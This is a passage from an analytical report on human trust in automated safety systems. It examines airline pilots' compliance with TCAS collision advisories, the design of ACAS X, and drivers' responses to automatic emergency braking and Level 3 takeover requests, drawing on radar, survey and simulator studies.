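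If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that they do not send both crews the same way. The system on the aircraft with the lower transponder address selects its instruction first and sends the other system a message, either "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Descend", which limits the instructions the other system can select. TCAS re-evaluates its advisory every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse it if the other aircraft does something unexpected.

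All these projections assume that the pilot starts to respond five seconds after the advisory and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity. From level flight, she would need another 3.1 seconds to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. ICAO expects pilots to respond to later advisories in the same encounter within 2.5 seconds, according to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020).

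Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from meeting, when TCAS tells one pilot to climb and the other to descend, each at 1,500 feet per minute. The first pilot climbs exactly as the design assumes and gains about 460 feet by the time the aircraft pass. Their vertical separation then depends on what the second pilot does.

| Second pilot's response | Vertical distance when they meet |
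|---|---|
| Descends as instructed | 920 feet |
| Descends, but starts five seconds late | 800 feet |
| Stays level | 460 feet |
| Climbs at the same rate | 0 feet |

If the second pilot does nothing, the distance between the aircraft is halved, but if the second pilot climbs, this cancels out the first pilot's correct response and leaves the aircraft on a collision course. Each second of delay in responding reduces the distance by only 25 feet. Modelling cited by Katz and colleagues suggests that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

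### The Überlingen collision

In 2002, DHL Flight 611 and Bashkirian Airlines Flight 2937 were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS instructed the DHL crew to descend and the Bashkirian crew to climb, but the air traffic controller told the Bashkirian crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS, the Bashkirian crew followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. Smith and colleagues note that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS.

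The Bashkirian crew had contradictory instructions from the controller and the warning system, and the rules at the time did not make clear which should prevail. Their decision to follow the controller is therefore weak evidence that they distrusted the system, because they may have believed that the controller was in charge.

According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), ICAO and national authorities responded by giving TCAS precedence over controllers. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports responding to an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions until it is clear of the conflict. Partly because of this accident, engineers also changed the software to improve how it reverses an advisory during an encounter.

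This order of precedence makes sense because the two TCAS units have already coordinated opposite directions, and a controller who does not know those directions could easily contradict one of them. TCAS also re-evaluates the situation every second, while European controllers' radar tracks update about every four seconds.

Under the rule, a TCAS instruction takes priority over the controller's, but the pilot still flies the aircraft and can refuse to comply. Unlike a clinician with a sepsis alert, she needs a safety reason to refuse, so her compliance is a poor measure of her trust in the system.

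### How often crews follow the advisory

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, has used radar to check whether crews obey the rule. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) covers 12 months of recordings, and more than nine million flight hours, from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. An aircraft's transponder reports each resolution advisory to the ground, so the researchers could compare each instruction with what the aircraft did next.

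The researchers left out advisories that lasted less than eight seconds, because the pilot might not have had time to respond. They also could not assess advisories that only told the pilot to avoid certain vertical speeds. That left 1,032 first advisories. They counted a crew as following the advisory if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed when they measured it. They classed a response as too weak if the aircraft had not changed its vertical speed enough, opposite if it was moving in the wrong vertical direction, and excessive if it had exceeded the required speed.

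| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 20% |

The improvement after 12 seconds came almost entirely from instructions to level off, which made up about two-thirds of all advisories. The share of these that crews followed rose from 43 to 63 per cent. For instructions to climb or descend, it rose only from 24 to 26 per cent. (The later measurements leave out advisories that had already ended, so the groups are not quite the same.)

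The 34 per cent figure for opposite responses is misleadingly high. TCAS usually tells a crew to level off when their aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude, with another aircraft 1,000 feet beyond. In a set of close encounters the researchers examined, vertical speed averaged more than 2,100 feet per minute. A pilot climbing at that speed who responded exactly as ICAO assumes would need more than nine seconds to level off. After eight seconds she would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute, and could be counted as flying in the opposite direction.

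Experts raised this problem after the first edition of the study, so the researchers added a second method. It checks whether the vertical speed has changed in the right direction since the advisory, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react and assuming a realistic acceleration. By this method, 55 per cent of crews were following the advisory after eight seconds, 31 per cent were responding weakly, 9 per cent were not responding, 4 per cent were responding excessively and only 1 per cent were doing the opposite.

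By then the original figures had spread. FlightGlobal reported that crews had flown in the opposite direction to 33 per cent of advisories, and that international associations of pilots and controllers found the non-compliance trend alarming. Michalski and Drozdowski now think the first method may count too many responses as opposite, but they want data recorded on board aircraft to confirm this. Both methods have been part of the industry's guidance for airlines since January 2022, according to *Assessment of Pilot Responses to RA*, a page about that guidance.

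By either method, however, crews followed no more than about a third of instructions to climb or descend. Crews who were in level flight when the instruction came followed it least often. Even by the second method, only 2 of 38 followed it, and 24 did not respond at all. These crews were told to leave an altitude where they expected to stay, whereas crews told to level off were usually about to do so anyway.

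Few encounters were close enough to show how much the crew's response mattered. Among those where TCAS had told a crew to descend, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically when the crew followed the advisory, 295 feet when it responded too weakly, and 60 feet when it responded in the opposite direction. This order is expected from the design of TCAS, but the averages come from only 18 encounters, only two of which involved an opposite response.

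### What pilots say they did

Pilots report failing to follow resolution advisories far less often than radar data shows. EUROCONTROL and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, surveyed 3,800 pilots in late 2016. Blajev and Drozdowski, in *TCAS RA not followed*, report that 37 per cent had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years, and that 15 per cent of those pilots said they had not followed one. The researchers estimated that crews fail to follow about 11 per cent of all advisories. The radar study's estimates were 62 per cent by its first method and 45 per cent by its second.

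Much of the gap probably arises because pilots remember slow and weak responses as compliance. Of those who admitted not following an advisory, 46 per cent had not manoeuvred, 6 per cent had gone the opposite way and 35 per cent had changed vertical speed too little. If those shares apply to the estimated 11 per cent of advisories, the survey compares with the second radar method roughly as follows.

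| Response | Survey | Radar, second method |
|---|---|---|
| None or opposite | 6% of advisories | 10% of advisories |
| Too weak | 4% of advisories | 31% of advisories |

The survey and the radar study differ only moderately on how often pilots ignore or contradict an advisory, but greatly on how often they respond too weakly. A pilot who starts to descend eight seconds after the instruction, and a little too gently, probably believes she followed it. Pilots may also have forgotten or concealed some failures, and those who answered the survey may be more interested in safety than most. The survey was also worldwide, while the radar study covered only part of Europe.

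### Distrust and other causes

The radar study did not investigate why crews failed to follow advisories. In the survey, only 5 per cent (about ten) of the pilots who had not followed an advisory gave distrust of TCAS as their main reason. The most common reason, given by 45 per cent, was that they could see the other aircraft and avoid it themselves. Another 15 per cent said the advisory was too short, and 11 per cent said they were close to the ground.

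A pilot who relies on her eyes may trust TCAS in general but be more confident in her own judgement at that moment, as in Lee and Moray's account of trust and self-confidence. This is risky, because the aircraft she can see may not be the one TCAS is warning her about. But visual contact cannot explain most of the radar results. Pilots can spot other aircraft more easily at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly, yet above about 29,000 feet crews still followed only 4 of 28 instructions to climb.

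Nuisance alerts probably cause a narrower kind of distrust. A Flight Safety Foundation article quotes an estimate that more than half of resolution advisories in Europe came from two situations in which an aircraft was about to level off 1,000 feet from another. Botargues points out in *The Airbus TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP)* that these advisories occur even when the crew has done everything correctly. The pilot knows she is going to level off, but TCAS uses only her present speed and direction. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots often wait until they reach their assigned altitude before responding. Such a pilot might still respond at once to an instruction to descend.

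Experience gives pilots little reason to respond faster. If TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of 62, jets without it would collide about once every 10 million flight hours instead of once every 650 million. Without TCAS, the radar study's nine million hours would have included about one collision, whereas TCAS issued advisories in 1,084 encounters. Even on this generous estimate, ignoring an advisory would nearly always be harmless. Pilots should still follow every advisory under the response rule, since a collision could kill hundreds of people, but a pilot could ignore them throughout her career without learning that this was a mistake.

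Surprise is another possible cause. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, calculated that a resolution advisory occurs about once in 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years. Someone who has never had one outside a simulator might well take more than five seconds to understand it and act. However, pilots in the survey were about as likely to follow a resolution advisory whether or not a traffic advisory had come first. That suggests surprise is not the main reason for refusing, but a survey cannot detect a delay of a few seconds.

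A heavy workload or startle, an involuntary reaction to a sudden stimulus, can also delay a pilot's response, even if she understands and trusts the warning. Neither the radar recordings nor the survey can separate workload, startle and reluctance, because all three may produce the same late manoeuvre.

The evidence on training is better. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* notes that some pilots have reported confusion about what TCAS was telling them, while others understood the advisory but disagreed with it. The training programme it describes used a simulator to give pilots conflicting information from TCAS and the controller, as at Überlingen, and increased their compliance in such conflicts. In the survey, 75 per cent of pilots who had followed an advisory had trained within the previous six months, compared with 64 per cent of the others.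 (The others included pilots who could not have followed the advisory, so the comparison is imperfect.)

Training exercises may need to be unexpected as well as realistic, because pilots who know that a warning is coming do not practise recognising one. Of the pilots who had followed an advisory, 46 per cent had been told about the exercise in advance during their training, compared with 58 per cent of those who had not followed one. The difference is modest and could have other explanations.

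Pilots who strongly distrust TCAS can turn off some or all of its advisories. Smith and colleagues describe a simulator study of 30 pilots in which crews who thought the system was malfunctioning tended to limit it to traffic advisories or put it on standby. This seems rare in normal flying. In two weeks of European airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found TCAS limited to traffic advisories for a sustained period on 0.6 per cent of flights, and they believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode by mistake.

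The evidence suggests that general distrust of TCAS explains few of the failures. Slow or hesitant flying probably explains most of them, and deliberate refusals seem to come mainly from pilots who think they can see the danger themselves. Persuading pilots that TCAS is reliable would therefore prevent fewer failures than helping them respond correctly in the first few seconds after an alert.

### Letting the autopilot respond

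Under standard IATA guidance, the crew disengages the autopilot and follows a collision-avoidance advisory smoothly and promptly by hand. Airbus has developed a function that has the autopilot carry out the advisory immediately if it is already on. Otherwise, the pilot flies the manoeuvre by following cues on her display.

When the autopilot is on, TCAS acts instead of only instructing, unless the crew overrides it, which they can do by disconnecting the autopilot. Unlike automatic ground avoidance in some fighter jets, it does not take the controls from a pilot who is flying by hand. Airbus presents this automatic response as a way to prevent excessive and incorrect reactions. Blajev and Drozdowski identify it as the only barrier that would limit the harm when pilots do not follow advisories correctly.

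According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, all A350s and A380s have the function, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. By September 2021, about a third of the A330s and A320-family aircraft in service had it. The radar study found no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but this is a weak test of the function's effect because most of the Airbus aircraft in the study probably lacked it and some crews would have been flying by hand.

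Pritchett and Fleming (2013) tested compliance more directly in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*. They had airline pilots fly a simulator in busy traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth and asked them to use their best judgement to resolve conflicts. On average, the pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of the time an advisory lasted, but they complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs. These figures can't be compared directly with the radar results, which come from single moments a few seconds after the advisory.

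Pritchett and Fleming tested three remedies. Training improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. The third remedy was an automatic response. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) describes it as linking TCAS to the autopilot, which then carries out any advisory that requires a change of vertical speed. The automatic response increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance for crossing climbs.

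In a crossing climb, one aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude before the two meet. For several seconds the manoeuvre appears to bring them closer, so a pilot might think the autopilot had made a mistake and take over. The experiment's published summary does not establish that this happened, but it would fit the results from the simulated smart home, where people accepted automatic action until it conflicted with what they wanted. Taking over is especially dangerous here because the pilot may reverse the manoeuvre after the other aircraft has begun its own.

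Pilots may accept such advisories more readily if they can see the reasons for them. In *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, an earlier simulator study of aircraft approaching parallel runways, Pritchett and Hansman (1997) found that people agreed with an alerting system significantly more when its criteria matched what their display showed. Pritchett and Fleming's display changes did not help in the same way, so improving the display is a less certain remedy than training.

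### Fewer nuisance alerts with ACAS X

Another approach is to give pilots fewer advisories that they consider unnecessary. Airbus's alert-prevention function, which Botargues describes, changes how an aircraft flies when it is about to level off, to try to reduce advisories. EUROCONTROL had suggested that the autopilot reduce vertical speed earlier in such cases, so that TCAS would no longer predict a collision.

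ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS, selects warnings differently. TCAS has so many interacting rules that changing one can affect safety and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. Katz and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote early papers on ACAS X, explain that its designers replaced most of these rules with a table that gives the expected cost of every possible advisory, including no advisory, in each situation. The system selects the option with the lowest expected cost.

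The version for airliners describes a situation by the difference in altitude between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory and the time until they are no longer safely separated horizontally. A computer calculates the table in advance, starting from the moment of a possible collision and working backwards:

- cost of an advisory now = its immediate cost + the average cost of the situations it could lead to, assuming the best choice in each

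The average weights each situation by its likelihood. A collision carries a very large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller one. If the penalty were 1,000,000 for a collision and 100 for an advisory, for example, the system would issue the advisory only if it reduced the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000. Raising the penalty for an advisory would reduce nuisance alerts but increase the risk of collision, so the designers spent 15 months adjusting the penalties and testing the results in simulations.

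The method also lets the system wait before instructing the pilot. If two aircraft are level at almost the same altitude and still some time apart, a small change could put either one above the other. An early instruction might then send the pilot the wrong way and have to be reversed, so the table may favour waiting until it is clearer which aircraft will be higher. Katz and colleagues consider it critical to pilots' trust that reversals and crossings are rare.

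ACAS X also models pilots more realistically. TCAS assumes a fixed response delay of five seconds, while ACAS X uses a range of delays, each with its own probability. Its table can therefore account for late responses, which the radar study suggests are common. ACAS X also allows for sensor errors by averaging the penalties over the situations the aircraft might be in.

Katz and colleagues describe the reduction in undesired alerts as dramatic, but that does not mean pilots will respond better. They will receive the same set of vertical instructions as before, and a table of costs is harder to explain to them than a rule. Fewer nuisance alerts should give them less reason to delay, but advisories will also become rarer, so pilots will have even less practice responding to a real one.

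## Driver assistance: emergency braking and requests to take over

Many new cars have two kinds of system that can act without asking the driver. Automatic emergency braking briefly applies the brakes when a crash is imminent, then returns control. Driving automation steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods, and the driver has to supervise it or take over when it reaches its limits. Both are on the fourth step of authority, because they act unless the driver overrides them. The driver's trust matters for emergency braking mainly when she decides whether to leave it on, but it matters for driving automation throughout the journey, because she has to keep judging how closely to watch the road.

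Production cars usually use machine-learned models to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, and rules written by engineers to help decide when to brake. In the simulator experiments described below, researchers set the car's failures in advance, so the results measure people's responses, not the abilities of any real car.

### From warning to braking

Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, describes how automatic emergency braking usually works. Cameras and radar monitor the road ahead, and forward collision warning generally alerts the driver first. If a collision is imminent and the driver does not respond appropriately, the car brakes by itself.

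The warning has to come much earlier than the braking because the driver needs time to react. The times in the table are based on a stationary obstacle, hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to press the pedal. Each time is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle at its current speed.

| Speed | Last point at which the car can brake and stop in time | Last point at which a warning is any use |
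|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 11 m (0.8 seconds) | 31 m (2.3 seconds) |
| 62 mph | 48 m (1.7 seconds) | 90 m (3.2 seconds) |
| 90 mph | 101 m (2.5 seconds) | 162 m (4.0 seconds) |

At 62 mph, the system has to warn the driver when the obstacle is still 90 metres away. If she has already seen it and is about to change lanes, the warning is a nuisance alert. Automatic braking can start 42 metres later, so it can have a stricter threshold than the warning, as the automatic gas valve can.

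In many cars, the driver can override automatic braking by pressing the accelerator firmly or by steering, though the details vary between models and she seldom has time to do so. If she takes 1.5 seconds to realise that the braking is needless and press the accelerator, a car travelling at 30 mph will already have slowed to about 3 mph, and one travelling at 62 mph to about 35 mph. At low speeds, she can do little to stop the braking once it starts, so her most useful override is to switch the system off before she sets out.

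### Benefits, false activations and switching off

The head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, says emergency braking is standard on almost all new light vehicles and prevents "countless crashes". *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) cites Cicchino's 2017 study of front-to-rear crash rates as part of its evidence that driver assistance reduces accidents.

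Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press report, describes complaints about false braking, most of them from truck drivers. The drivers told regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves had triggered the brakes. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, and the investigation was still open in late 2026. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane, where another vehicle could hit them from behind. A false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the 18 complaints, because many drivers never complain and the trucks' total mileage is unknown.

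As with the gas alarms, most activations can be false even if the system rarely makes mistakes. If a car needs to brake for its driver once every 100,000 miles and brakes falsely once every 50,000, two out of three activations will be false. Even the true one may not look like a success, since a driver who was about to brake will never know whether she would have stopped in time. Airline pilots must normally comply with collision warnings, but a driver who loses patience may be able to turn the system off from a menu.

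Drivers leave other assistance features unused. Khastgir and colleagues cite a 2014 study of Volvo drivers by Eichelberger and McCartt, which reported that drivers used features such as adaptive cruise control and lane departure warning for 51 per cent of highway driving time. People may leave emergency braking on more often, because it does nothing on most journeys, whereas a lane warning sounds whenever the driver drifts.

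### The US rule on emergency braking

In May 2024, NHTSA issued a standard requiring forward collision warning, automatic emergency braking and pedestrian emergency braking on all new light vehicles. It gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, and small-volume manufacturers a year longer. The agency amended the standard that November to clarify the requirements for the warning's sounds and visual signals, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

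The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how, by April 2026, the litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left manufacturers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 and the later one to September 2032. The original deadlines stand until the agency completes the rulemaking, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the change is final.

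NHTSA based the proposal on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Its administrator said the extra time would ensure the systems were "thoroughly tested, reliable, and trusted by American drivers". CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The consumer group NCL cites a projection that the rule would save at least 362 lives and mitigate 24,321 injuries a year. Doubling the annual figure to 724 does not give the number of deaths a two-year delay would cause, because most new cars already have some form of emergency braking and older cars would stay on the road whatever the deadline.

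The tests for avoiding a vehicle ahead go up to about 62 mph. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the proposal also clarifies that systems should intervene at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. The 62 and 90 mph figures are compatible if a car has to brake at 90 mph but may still hit the vehicle ahead. Stricter requirements at high speed could make false activations harder to prevent, because the car has to start braking when the obstacle is further away and harder to identify.

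The standard includes tests to limit false activations. Track tests can show that a car does not brake for a particular harmless object, but they cannot measure how often it will brake falsely in ordinary traffic. To be 95 per cent confident that a car model brakes falsely less than once in 50,000 miles, a tester would need to drive about 150,000 miles without a false activation. The standard also requires cars to detect certain malfunctions and alert the driver, which protects drivers who assume that the system is working because it has given no alerts.

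### Taking over from an automated car

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) divides driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may do something else as long as she can respond to a request to take over. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if she does not respond. The SAE levels describe how driving and watching the road are divided between the car and the driver, so they are not the same as the five steps of authority.

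A Level 3 takeover request is an unusual warning because it signals that the system is about to give up its authority rather than use it. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues studied how 20 drivers responded to such requests in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa. Each driver made two half-hour journeys and answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself. On one journey, the car handled a work zone, missing lane lines and a sharp curve by itself, and requested a takeover only for a slow vehicle ahead and the motorway exit. On the other, it requested a takeover for all five.

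The researchers used comfort as a stand-in for trust and asked each driver about it 18 times during the session. The less capable car did not make drivers significantly less comfortable. Some drivers were comfortable from the start, others became comfortable gradually, and only one showed a sustained decline. With 20 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. The less capable car also gave a warning every time it needed help, so drivers may have seen its requests as part of the service rather than as failures.

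In the four events before the exit, drivers took control an average of 4.1 seconds after the request. But many needed more than 20 seconds to resume a normal pattern of looking at the road, and their steering stayed unusually variable for up to 30 seconds. A car travelling at 62 mph covers about 115 metres in 4.1 seconds and more than 550 metres in 20. For much of that distance, the driver could be steering without being fully ready for another hazard. This agrees with the general finding that people recover less well from failures when more of the task is automated.

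Drivers do not always take over earlier when the request comes earlier. Before the exit, the car gave three alerts of increasing urgency, ten seconds apart. The largest group of drivers took over about 22 seconds after the first alert, just after the most urgent one. Waiting was reasonable because the exit was planned and nothing dangerous was approaching, but it suggests that drivers who know a stronger alert is coming may treat the first one as information. In a test-track study that Schwarz and colleagues cite, drivers took just over 2 seconds to respond to an urgent alert and 17 seconds to respond to one given in stages.

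Too little notice leads to worse decisions even if the driver takes over in time. Schwarz and colleagues also cite an experiment that compared takeover requests issued five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but with five seconds' notice they braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. The average takeover time is therefore a poor guide to how early a car should request a takeover.

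### Telling drivers about the car's limits

The designers of a Level 3 car know roughly which situations it cannot handle, so they could tell drivers before the first journey. Khastgir and colleagues tested whether this helps. Of the 56 people they recruited, 48 completed the experiment, in which an automated car drove around a simulated university campus. The participants sat in the passenger seat and could stop the car by pressing a button. Each complete run included five hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly stepped out and a traffic light in fog. The weaker of the two systems tested could handle one of these hazards, and the stronger could handle four.

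After the first run, the researchers explained in plain language what the system could not do and why. For example, they said the car had a cheap camera that worked poorly in rain, snow and fog, and could not determine who had priority at a roundabout. The participants then made a second run with the same system. A control group of 15 tried both systems without any explanation, and their trust did not change significantly between runs. The table gives the averages for the other 33, with trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

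| | Weaker system, before | Weaker system, after | Stronger system, before | Stronger system, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Needless stops per person | 0.47 | 2.67 | 2.41 | 1.67 |
| Crashes per person | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Trust in the weaker system, which handled only one hazard, doubled after participants learned how limited it was. Khastgir and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge helps people calibrate their trust, but well-calibrated participants should have trusted a system that handled four hazards far more, and the explanations almost removed the difference. Participants may have been rating whether the car behaved as described, or how well they could cope with it. The researchers asked separately about trust "with" the system, meaning the ability to work around its limits, and that rating did not rise significantly.

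Behaviour changed in the opposite direction from trust. People who knew the weaker system's limits stopped it needlessly more than five times as often, and crashed much less. They were probably right to be cautious. The experiment deducted 10,000 points for a crash and 200 for a needless stop, and awarded 200 for a necessary stop, so stopping the car was the better choice whenever the chance that it would fail exceeded about 2 per cent. With the stronger system, neither needless stops nor crashes changed significantly.

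The experiment's design may also explain some of the rise in needless stops. Every participant crashed during the first run with the weaker system, and a crash ended the run, so they had less time for needless stops. The explanation always came before the second run, and by then participants had already met at least some of the hazards, so experience could account for part of the fall in crashes.

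An introduction can also make drivers less safe if it raises their trust without teaching them anything useful. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) cites an experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, who gave 40 drivers an introduction written either to raise or to lower their trust in a Level 3 car. The drivers then spent 17 minutes on a simulated motorway, with another task to do while the car drove. The introductions had a medium effect on reported trust.

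Drivers who had read the favourable introduction looked less at the road and more at their other task. When they had to take over to avoid an obstacle, they took 1.2 seconds longer, and six of them hit it, while none of the drivers with the unfavourable introduction did. The published summary also reports that the favourable group had higher odds of overruling the car in two harmless situations, which is hard to reconcile with their greater trust. The slower takeover and the collisions matter more for safety, but six collisions are too few to estimate how much an advertisement might raise the risk on real roads.

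These two experiments suggest that reported trust is a poor measure of how good an introduction to the system is. Both introductions raised reported trust, but the one Khastgir and colleagues gave led to fewer crashes, while the other led to more. Khastgir and colleagues had told people where the car would fail, which gave them a reason to intervene at the right moments.

Practice may help drivers more than a description of the system does. Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems reported in 2017 that familiarising drivers with takeover requests beforehand affects both their takeover performance and their trust. Khastgir and colleagues say their results differ from that study's, and suggest that its participants did not learn how the system worked. In the Iowa experiment, drivers tended to feel more comfortable resuming control on their second journey than their first, although the difference was not statistically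 significant. Airline pilots rehearse their responses to collision warnings in simulators, but drivers are not required to do anything equivalent.

### When the car fails without warning

Drivers in the Iowa experiment could rely on a request to take over whenever the car needed help, but this was not assured in half of the trials in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 72 volunteers in a simulated Level 3 car and analysed the 50 whose sessions ran correctly. Each volunteer completed four journeys of about five minutes.

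The car followed another vehicle at a safe distance for two to four minutes, then started to tailgate. When the vehicle in front slowed down, the time to a possible collision fell below five seconds. The message "Warning: Please Brake" then appeared on the screen on two of the four journeys, while on the other two the volunteer driver had to notice the problem unaided. After each journey, the volunteers answered three questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about whether they understood the system, agreed with its decisions and found it trustworthy. The researchers averaged the answers into one trust score.

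| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

Warnings raised the score in both kinds of traffic, although the car tailgated every time. Part of the increase may reflect understanding rather than trust, because a warning makes it easier to tell what the car is doing. Heavy traffic lowered the score only when there was a warning.

The volunteers also became more sceptical of automated cars in general. Before the experiment, 74 per cent agreed that they would feel safe in one, but afterwards 28 per cent did. Trust fell clearly on eight of the questionnaire's 12 statements, including those about trusting the car's decisions and being willing to let it drive when tired. The share who preferred always to keep manual control rose from 50 to 66 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant.

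It was reasonable to lose trust in a car that tailgated on every journey. But the questions were about automated driving as a whole, and one faulty simulated car is weak evidence about other automated cars. The volunteers' trust seems to have had low specificity, in Lee and See's term. The paper reports only trust, not takeover times or crashes, so it is unclear whether the volunteers who lost the most trust also intervened sooner.

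Trust may recover quickly if nothing else goes wrong. Kraus et al. measured it repeatedly during automated motorway drives in two simulator experiments. Trust rose while the car drove without errors, fell after a malfunction, and recovered as the car continued to drive normally. In the first experiment, with 31 participants, ordinary takeover requests also caused a temporary fall. In the second, drivers who had learned beforehand why the car might malfunction, and what it would do then, showed no such fall.

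A quick recovery of trust is useful if the malfunction was harmless and the car then returned to a safe state, but it is a mistake if the malfunction revealed a lasting weakness. If a car's sensors work poorly in fog, weeks of faultless driving in clear weather may restore the driver's trust without showing how the car will perform in fog.

### Needless intervention

Drivers can also take over when the car is handling the situation. An unnecessary stop in traffic can cause a crash, and a driver who keeps disengaging the automation loses whatever benefit it offers. In an experiment on city driving, *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), drivers disengaged the automation less often when the car communicated what it detected around it, and they took over no more slowly when they needed to.

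In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) found a similar effect among people overseeing cars remotely. They asked 24 people to watch videos from three to nine automated cars at a time and to call a remote driver if one got stuck. A timer showed how long each car had been stationary, and a text message gave the reason for the stop. After ten seconds, the border of the video turned amber. The researchers removed this alert for one long stop in each 15-minute trial, expecting people to miss more of the cars that needed help.

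The amber border alert reduced both needless and necessary interventions. Bogg and Birrell attribute the needless ones partly to action bias, a preference for acting over waiting, and think the alert reassured people that the car was aware of its situation.

A simpler explanation is that participants interpreted the display as they had been instructed. They had learned that amber meant the car had stopped, probably only briefly, and green meant it had not stopped. Without the amber alert, the border presumably stayed green while the car was plainly stationary, so a person could reasonably conclude that something was wrong with the car and call for help. If so, the alert reduced interventions because people acted on its meaning, not because it calmed an urge to act.

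The car's text messages had a stronger influence. Participants helped 92 per cent of the time when a car requested help, and left it alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not. The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and the display did not show progress. Several participants suggested letting them see the passengers. Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car confirm when it is working as expected and send no message when it is unsure. That could be risky, because a broken connection would also prevent messages from arriving.

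These people were not in the car and only had to decide whether to call someone else. A driver has to take the wheel herself, so she may be more reluctant to intervene, or quicker to do so if she feels in danger. Drivers who were quick to intervene would have had many chances to do so needlessly in Schwarz and colleagues' more capable car, but they were also playing a trivia game for a bonus, which may have discouraged them.

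### Why drivers find trust hard to calibrate

Drivers start out knowing less about their system than the operators of most other safety systems do. Khastgir and colleagues note that people do not read manuals and that dealers rarely explain a system's limits well. Advertisements may be a driver's main source of information, and the experiment by Körber and colleagues suggests that an overly favourable one could lead drivers to trust the system too much. A software update may later change how the car behaves without the driver receiving any new training.

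Drivers correct these first impressions slowly, because failures are rare. Suppose the driver of one car must suddenly take over once in 10,000 miles on average, and the driver of another once in 100,000. The chance of driving 5,000 miles without such an emergency is about 61 per cent in the first car and 95 per cent in the second. Most drivers would therefore have the same uneventful experience with either car, although emergencies are ten times as frequent in one, and each uneventful mile would give them a reason to check less often. Kraus et al. cite studies of adaptive cruise control in which trust grew over the first days and weeks of use, so this pattern is not confined to short laboratory sessions.

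Simulators cannot easily reproduce such long quiet periods. The tailgating car failed about once every three miles, and Khastgir and colleagues fitted five hazards into ten minutes. Participants had good reason to stay alert, so drivers on real roads may respond more slowly to a first failure after months of trouble-free driving. But because a simulated crash hurts nobody, some participants may take risks they would avoid in traffic. Participants in two of the experiments were also young, with average ages of 24 and 26.

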